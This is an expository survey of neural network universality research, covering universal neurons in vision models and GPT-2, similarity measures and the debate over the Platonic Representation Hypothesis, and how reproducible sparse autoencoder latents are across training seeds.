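Each network depends on the directions along which its neurons lie, even though those directions differ between seeds. Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell about as far as it did when random, untrained weights replaced the rotated layers. When two networks shared their first two blocks of layers, their remaining neurons matched much better, so at least some of the differences between networks start in the early layers and carry forward.

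### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

Some individual neurons recur even in networks with different designs. Olah and colleagues based their case for universality on two families of neurons. Each curve detector responds to curved edges at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth region on the other, such as where an object in focus meets a blurred background. Olah and colleagues showed examples of both families in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They offered seven lines of evidence that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves, but did not repeat this analysis for the other three networks.

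Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, studied the second family in more detail. They found fifteen of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 and similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also examined the incoming weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3. In each network, the detectors combined the same two kinds of input, one sensitive to fine detail and one to smooth regions, on opposite sides of the detector's field of view.

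This comes close to the full test that Olah and colleagues proposed, because it compares both the feature and the weights that produce it. But it covers only one family, and the researchers were looking for counterparts of neurons they already knew. They reported no correlations between networks and did not count the neurons without counterparts. The evidence shows that some neurons recur in quite different networks, but not what share of neurons do.

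### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured this share in five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models, each trained from a different random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models of the same size and averaged the four results. They then repeated the calculation with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The first average minus the second is the neuron's *excess correlation*.

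Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no threshold is principled. They ran the same test on Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.3% | 1,253 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.2% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.3% | about 460 |

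Gurnee and colleagues summarize these results as "1-5%", but two of the three models are near the bottom of that range. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal neurons.

The matches were consistent across seeds. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best correlation was on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

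Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single uncommon property. The outputs of other neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, tend to follow a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then used several hundred automated tests to sort them into families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word. They were the most common type and appeared mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters had a universal neuron.
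- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text the token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Japan.

The families that respond to a token's identity or position are less surprising, because both are part of the model's input and all five seeds share the same vocabulary. Syntax and semantic neurons are better evidence of convergence because a model has to infer syntax and meaning from the text.

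#### What some of the neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues also studied the effects of neurons on the rest of the model. In the second half of the network, many neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become more common. This pattern was nearly the same in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium.

One of two causal experiments on other roles examined a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. The model divides the residual stream by the stream's standard deviation before computing the logits, so a neuron that adds a large vector in an otherwise irrelevant direction shrinks everything else. If this halves two logits of 4 and 2, the first token's probability, counting only those two tokens, falls from 88% to 73%. When Gurnee and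 colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, the predictions became less certain but the ranking of tokens barely changed. They warn that this does not prove the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty, and in some cases a higher value made the predictions more certain.

The second experiment concerned attention heads, the parts that make up an attention block. Heads often attend to the first token, which contributes very little to their output, so this effectively switches them off. When the researchers removed one neuron's contribution to the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

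These experiments show that single neurons can have specific functions. But Gurnee and colleagues chose the neurons based on their weights, so the experiments do not test whether universal neurons as a group matter more than other neurons.

### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested universal neurons as a group. They compared five seeds of GPT-2 small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training), using 5 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal relative to one other model at a time, rather than averaging over four models.

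| Excess correlation above | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the increase happened before the first checkpoint, so the study cannot show when universal neurons first form. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share of universal neurons.

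Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero. This raised the prediction loss and changed the model's predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons hardly matter, which is difficult to believe. They also call the non-universal neurons a control group but do not give its size. A better control would match the universal neurons in number, layer and size of weights, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights. Without that comparison, the result is only weak evidence that universality itself identifies important neurons.

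### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

Researchers interpret low rates of matching differently. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) cites the study by Li and colleagues when it says the universality hypothesis is unlikely to hold in a strict sense. Gurnee and colleagues take their low share of matching neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behavior. On that view, two networks could share all their features and still have few matching neurons, as in the example of the 45° rotation.

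Superposition can make the matches weaker still. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, describe a case like the following, in which two networks each store six independent features of equal variance in three neurons:

| Neuron | Features in network P | Features in network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
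| 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 1 |

Each neuron in P shares at most one of its two features with any neuron in Q, so no correlation exceeds 0.5. Under the criterion used for GPT-2, no neurons would count as universal, even though the two networks have identical features. A neuron that mixes n features equally has a correlation of at most 1/√n with a neuron that represents only one of them, so the limit falls from 0.58 for three features to 0.33 for nine.

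Longon and colleagues also trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5, even when the comparison included only features that both networks had learned. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared latents instead of neurons. With 32 neurons, where both networks had learned nearly all 64 features, the matching score rose close to 1. They used an untrained autoencoder as a control to check that the improvement did not come merely from having more, sparser units.

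With 8 neurons, switching to latents lowered the score. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two networks had learned fewer features in common. If so, the 32-neuron pair had the same features in different arrangements, while the 8-neuron pair had partly different features. Neurons matched poorly in both pairs, so we can't use poor matching to tell the two cases apart.

Most GPT-2 neurons have bell-shaped output distributions, as a sum of many unrelated features would. This is some evidence that neurons are the wrong unit to compare, but the distributions would look the same if only one network had learned those features. The low share of recurring neurons therefore shows that most neurons don't recur, but not whether the features do.

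One way to separate the explanations is to compare networks using better units than neurons, such as the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on different language models. If the networks share features, matches should become more common as the dictionaries improve, and should remain much more common than matches between untrained dictionaries. A failure to match would be harder to interpret, since the dictionary might have missed the feature.

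A more direct test would use neurons that clearly respond to one property but have no counterpart in the second network. Mixing in the first network could not explain the mismatch, so researchers would need to find out whether the second network represents the property in another form. If a linear map failed to find it, the result would be inconclusive, because *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas in which superposition also lowers the scores of linear regression. Finding it would not be enough either, since a linear map could detect the current token in almost any language model. Researchers would also have to change the representation in the second network and check that its predictions change in the same way as when they change the neuron in the first. Gurnee and colleagues sorted only universal neurons into families, so their study does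 not show how many neurons in GPT-2 would suit this test.

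## Similarity between whole representations

Networks A and B store the same two features, but the feature directions in B are rotated 45° from those in A, so the networks have no closely matching neurons. The distance between any two inputs' activations is still the same in both. Many researchers therefore compare whole layers. They run two networks on the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. A network's *representation* of a set of inputs here means all their activations at one layer.

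The best-known claim of this kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which predicted that as vision models and language models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even though they receive different types of input. Several papers from 2026 dispute the evidence, and others defend it.

### Measures of similarity

Every measure ignores some differences between networks, and much of the dispute comes down to which differences matter.

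SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) keeps the directions along which each network's activations vary most. It then pairs directions from the two networks so that their values correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. The resulting score does not depend on the discarded directions, or on any rotation or stretching of the ones kept. Researchers have also applied SVCCA to the directions in feature dictionaries.

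Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each of two networks, researchers list the distances between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists. Rotating either network's representations does not change the correlation. If researchers correlate ranks, the correlation also stays the same under any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

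Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. Let K be the table of inner products between all pairs of activations in one network, after subtracting the average activation, and let L be the same table for the other network. Then

CKA = sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA equals 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotations and uniform changes of scale don't affect it, but stretching one direction more than another lowers it. Directions with high variance dominate the sums.

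The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average fraction of an input's k nearest neighbors that are the same in both networks. It ignores the exact distances, the order of the k neighbors and the arrangement of inputs farther away.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a trained linear map with an offset. If the combined network performs well, the map has made the representations compatible. The test does not detect differences that the map can undo, or differences in information that the later layers do not need. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched together image classifiers trained on different datasets and found early layers easier to exchange than later ones.

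The earlier example also included a network C, which gives each feature its own neuron, as A does, but stores the second feature at three times the strength. The measures treat B and C differently:

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, keeping both directions | 1 | 1 |
| RSA | 1 | Below 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 1 | Depends on the inputs |
| Stitching | No loss | No loss |

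The two features have variances of 1 and 1 in A and 1 and 9 in C, so the CKA of A and C is (1 × 1 + 1 × 9) ÷ √((1² + 1²) × (1² + 9²)) = 10 ÷ √164, or about 0.78.

#### An example with four inputs

Suppose a vision model receives four photographs and a language model receives their captions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each model represents each input as a point on a line.

| Input | Vision position | Language position | Nearest in vision | Nearest in language |
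|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 0 | 2 | Horse on grass | Dog on sofa |
| Horse on grass | 1 | 0 | Dog on grass | Dog on grass |
| Cat on sofa | 5 | 5 | Dog on sofa | Dog on sofa |
| Dog on sofa | 7 | 3 | Cat on sofa | Dog on grass |

The nearest neighbors agree for the horse and the cat but not for the two dogs, so the score for k = 1 is 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the two sofa photographs to positions 500 and 502 in the vision model would not change the score.

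For k = 2, each input shares one of its two neighbors, and the score is again 0.5. Chance agreement is k ÷ (n − 1) for n inputs, which is 1/3 for k = 1 and 2/3 for k = 2. A score of 0.5 is therefore above chance for k = 1 but below chance for k = 2.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on images or text converge on the same statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. Images and text correspond to those shadows.

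They first compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places, using k = 10. Models that solved more of 19 image-classification tasks shared more neighbors with each other. However, 49 of the models were small networks of a single design trained on various real and artificial image sets, so some of the weak models may have differed from the rest because of their unusual training images.

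The main experiment compared vision transformers with three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues computed the score for every combination of layers and kept the highest. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbors with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Scores were higher for CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, and fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification.

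The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbors were also neighbors in the language model, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. They found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred nearest neighbors partly because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

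Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to express and find it. Third, deep networks tend toward simple solutions, a bias the researchers expect to grow with size. None of these causes guarantees that networks will converge on a single representation. For example, networks trained on modular addition learn different frequencies, which place different numbers next to each other.

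A mathematical argument shows how two kinds of data could lead to one geometry. Certain contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, end up with inner products equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If two events each occur in 10% of time windows and occur together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = ln 5, or about 1.6. The value is the same whether a camera or a written record captures the events, provided that each event has exactly one image and one description. Real images and captions do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not convey a solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect such gaps in information to limit how similar the representations can become.

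### Scores inflated by the size of the models

Two unrelated representations can have a high CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that when inputs are paired at random, the average CKA is √(pq) ÷ (n − 1), where p and q are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two representations and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two representations score about 0.10 by chance if each varies equally along 100 directions, and about 0.49 if each varies equally along 500. The mutual nearest-neighbor score, computed with ten neighbors, has a chance level of about 0.01 in both cases.

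The highest score also rises with depth, even if every similarity is accidental, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption goes with which image and recomputing the highest score. If s is the original score and τ is a threshold that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

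Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

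The inflation is real, but the correction may remove too much. Suppose that a small model's best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and its threshold is 0.20, while a larger model has a best score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the order reverses. Yet the larger model's high threshold may come from a different pair of layers than its best score. Shi and colleagues found that thresholds do follow the layers with the highest chance scores, and that the effect of calibration varies between model families:

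| Language models | Rank correlation of CKA with size | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families. This makes it hard to treat the loss of the CKA trend as evidence against convergence, but it does not establish the trend either, partly because two of the families had only three sizes each. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to what Shi and colleagues predicted. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, normalizing the activations differently turned a positive trend into a perfectly negative one.

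### Agreement that fades on larger datasets

A set of 1,024 images is sparse, so an image's nearest neighbors may have little in common with it. In the four-input example, the horse on grass has the same nearest neighbor in both models partly because there are few alternatives. Adding a cow on grass and a horse in a stable to the set could remove this match without any change to the models, because the nearest neighbor might become the cow in the vision model and the other horse in the language model.

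In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for the neighbors of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With 15 million image-caption pairs, the vision-language score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When k stayed at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, the vision-language score was stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. On this view, the "local" neighborhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis are also coarse, since ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set.

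Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection with a fixed k compares the models at shorter distances, so the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. In their measurements, each doubling of the number of images reduced the typical overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between vision models, and by less than 1% between copies of one Pythia model trained from different seeds. Comparing at shorter distances therefore barely lowers the score for models that agree in detail. Both sides accept the measurements but disagree about whether convergence requires agreement at every scale. The claim that models agree on broad categories is much weaker than the claim that they share a model of reality.

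A second experiment by Koepke and colleagues fits their conclusion less well, because fine structure matched about as well as coarse structure when measured with RSA. They gave ImageNet photographs captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models only up to 100–250 words, and overall agreement reached just 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. But within single categories, such as one breed of dog, it reached 77–85%. Between category averages, the agreement between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

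#### Whether newer models continue the trend

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test the prediction that agreement grows with capability. Newer models did not follow the original trend on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The original trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than their average did. It did somewhat better when the researchers measured capability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion.

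In reply, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the Wikipedia captions are too noisy. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated the neighbor score with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. The neighbor score did not correlate significantly with performance on GSM8K, a set of math problems, which suggests that the trend is specific to knowledge about the world.

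With better captions, vision-language scores also rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type, so the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported was low partly because of their data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that similarity depends on the evaluation inputs as well as the models. But Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 items at a time, so their results do not resolve the objection about fine detail.

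### Convergence from shared data and training

Even strong agreement between networks would not show that they converge on reality, because it might have another cause. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) attribute such agreement to overlapping constraints, which for a network include its training data, architecture and objective. In biology, an *Umwelt* is the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red, and more brain capacity would not give them human vision.

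This account predicts that some systems share some representations, and that differences between systems are systematic adaptations. Bosch and colleagues contrast this with the view that all good representations are alike and the differences are mostly error. They review evidence from animals, people and networks, including the finding that many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. Such differences are evidence against the claim that every capable system already has the same representation. They are weaker evidence against eventual convergence, because Huh and colleagues also expect systems with different information to differ.

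The two hypotheses share much of their explanation. In the argument from many tasks, common constraints are already the cause of convergence, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and common hardware could make models alike. The hypotheses differ on whether the constraints on capable systems will become similar enough to leave only one solution. Comparing today's models cannot settle this, because popular language and vision models learn from overlapping parts of the internet and often use the same transformer design.

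There is better evidence that the training objective matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict representations of missing parts of the input instead of the parts themselves. It reports that a text encoder with 109 million weights agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. If so, choosing a suitable objective is a more effective way to produce agreement than increasing scale.

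Shi and colleagues also prove, for an idealized learner, that two contrastive objectives can lead to different geometries however much data is available. If D is the squared distance between two inputs under one objective, the squared distance under the other is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order of distances stays the same, so all nearest neighbors match, but CKA stays below 1. This result does not describe the real models, although it would explain the Aristotelian pattern. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, allowing for any order-preserving distortion typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch in distances than a straight-line fit did.

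### From geometry to features

Geometric agreement, like an exact linear map, does not establish a common list of features. Consider four inputs at the corners of a square:

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| Big dog | (1, 1) |
| Small dog | (1, −1) |
| Big cat | (−1, 1) |
| Small cat | (−1, −1) |

One dictionary could have latents for dog, cat, big and small, with two active on each input. Another could have a latent for each combination (big dog, small dog, big cat and small cat), with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct every activation exactly. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbor comparisons give no reason to prefer either dictionary, since they depend only on the relations between the four activations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the broader philosophical objection that structural similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about.

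The agreement may also involve only a small part of each representation. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between vision and language models, although the language models' activations had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. For most models, keeping only enough directions to account for 40% of the variance preserved or slightly raised the score. Two models could therefore agree well by this measure and still differ in most of the features that a large dictionary would contain.

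Comparing labeled directions gives more specific evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. Across language and vision models, these directions mostly matched after a single rotation. Rotating a word's direction from a text-only model and inserting it into a vision-language model's representation of part of an image changed which object the vision-language model reported there. This shows that the vision-language model can use the direction, which similarity scores cannot show. But vision-language models also train on text, and the method covers only properties that correspond to a word or class chosen in advance.

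Disagreement between latents is equally weak evidence against shared geometry. In the example of the square, the latent for "dog" points along (1, 0) and the latent for "big dog" points along (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is only 0.71. No latent in one dictionary has a closer match in the other, even though both dictionaries describe the same four activations. Before attributing such a mismatch to a difference between two networks, researchers need to know how often two dictionaries for the same network disagree.

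## Whether a dictionary finds the same features twice

In practice, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings, but from different random starting weights, learn dictionaries that only partly agree. If a network has a definite list of features and training finds it, the two dictionaries should contain the same latents in a different order.

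### Deciding when two latents match

Latents, like neurons, come in an arbitrary order, so researchers first have to pair them up. They usually compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose one dictionary has latents P, Q and R, another has U, V and W, and the cosines are as follows:

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
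| P | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The maximum cosine rule allows many-to-one matching, and here it matches both P and Q to U, and R to W. All three cosines exceed the usual threshold of 0.7, so the latents P, Q and R all count as shared, even though U is used twice and V has no close counterpart.

One-to-one matching maximizes the total cosine instead. Pairing P with U, Q with V and R with W gives a total of 2.40, while swapping U and V lowers it to 2.00. Q is therefore matched with V at 0.55, and two of the three latents are shared. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one, which would be impractical with thousands of latents.

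Each latent also has two directions. The decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder direction determines when the latent is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the two kinds of direction separately. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the table above lists decoder cosines, and the encoder directions of R and W have a cosine of 0.6, R fails this test and P is the only shared latent. The same two dictionaries can share 100%, 67% or 33% of their latents, depending on the rule.

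A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46°, is hard to reach by chance in a space with many dimensions, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give some empirical support for the 0.7 threshold. They added latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, presumably because they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Latents with closer counterparts tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction included the same information twice. For Gemma 2 2B, however, Leask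 and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, so 0.7 is not a natural boundary for every model.

### How much two training runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under the strict rule, the two shared 42% of their latents. The cosines of matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so most latents had either a clear counterpart or nothing close. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was 30%.

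More runs on Pythia-160M recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fit the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero, which suggests some latents would stay unmatched after many more runs.

The overlap depended on the training settings. Wider dictionaries and those with a higher L0 shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders did. These differences may explain why earlier results looked more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite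 earlier work in which GPT-2 dictionaries shared more than 90% of their latents. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU.

Unmatched latents can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Latents found in more of the nine dictionaries scored higher on average, but many found in only one also scored well. One of these activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10, and that partner responded to characters embedded in longer, often non-English words. A single training run therefore misses some latents that a person would consider informative.

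### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With only two runs, researchers cannot tell a latent that appears half the time from one that almost never appears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated a reappearance rate, the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called latents stable if the rate was 95% or more and unstable if it was 5% or less.

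The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The mean rate is also the fraction of latents that an average pair of runs shares, so we can compare it with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Some of the gap probably comes from the matching rule, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They also let several latents share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents.

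Ignoring the encoder can greatly increase the share of latents counted as matched. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both measures to the same dictionaries. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder counterpart above 0.7, but fewer than 2% passed the strict test. The two language-model studies also differ in the model, the part of the network and the number of latents. The GPT-2 dictionaries had half as many latents as the Pythia-160M ones, and narrower dictionaries tend to agree more. The available results do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two studies.

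#### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues set four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to zero, which more than makes up for this difference. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and had a modest effect on the model's prediction loss, while removing the stable latents worsened both much more. The lower frequency of unstable latents therefore does not explain the result alone. However, the dictionary explained only 89% of the variance, and the test cannot measure anything in the remaining 11%.

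Stable and unstable latents also had different descriptions. Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

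#### Other autoencoders and other models

The type of autoencoder had a large effect on GPT-2 layer 7, even with the number of latents fixed:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
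| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU dictionaries were by far the most reproducible, but they explained less variance at a similar L0. This looks like a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although JumpReLU dictionaries largely avoided it. With an L0 of 93, they explained as much variance as TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 80 and had about a third as many unstable latents.

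The effect of width was less consistent than the earlier study suggested. The next table gives the share of unstable latents in TopK dictionaries of three sizes:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

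In GPT-2's layer 4, wider dictionaries were more reproducible, while in Pythia-160M's layer 7, nearly half of the latents became unstable at the largest dictionary size. Seed dependence therefore varies between models, and even between layers of the same model.

### How much data reproducible latents need

If two runs disagree because neither has seen enough data, more data should bring them together. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. They also reported a weaker measure, counterpart agreement, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to choose the same partner but sets no minimum cosine. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

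| Autoencoder | Tokens | Counterpart agreement | Strictly shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per activation across a batch, rather than the number for each activation. Its dictionaries reconstructed activations well long before their latents matched the reference. Loss recovered averaged 0.7 percentage points below the reference with 5 million tokens and 0.2 points below with 25 million. Stopping training when reconstruction stopped improving would therefore produce a dictionary that performed almost as well as the reference but contained mostly different latents.

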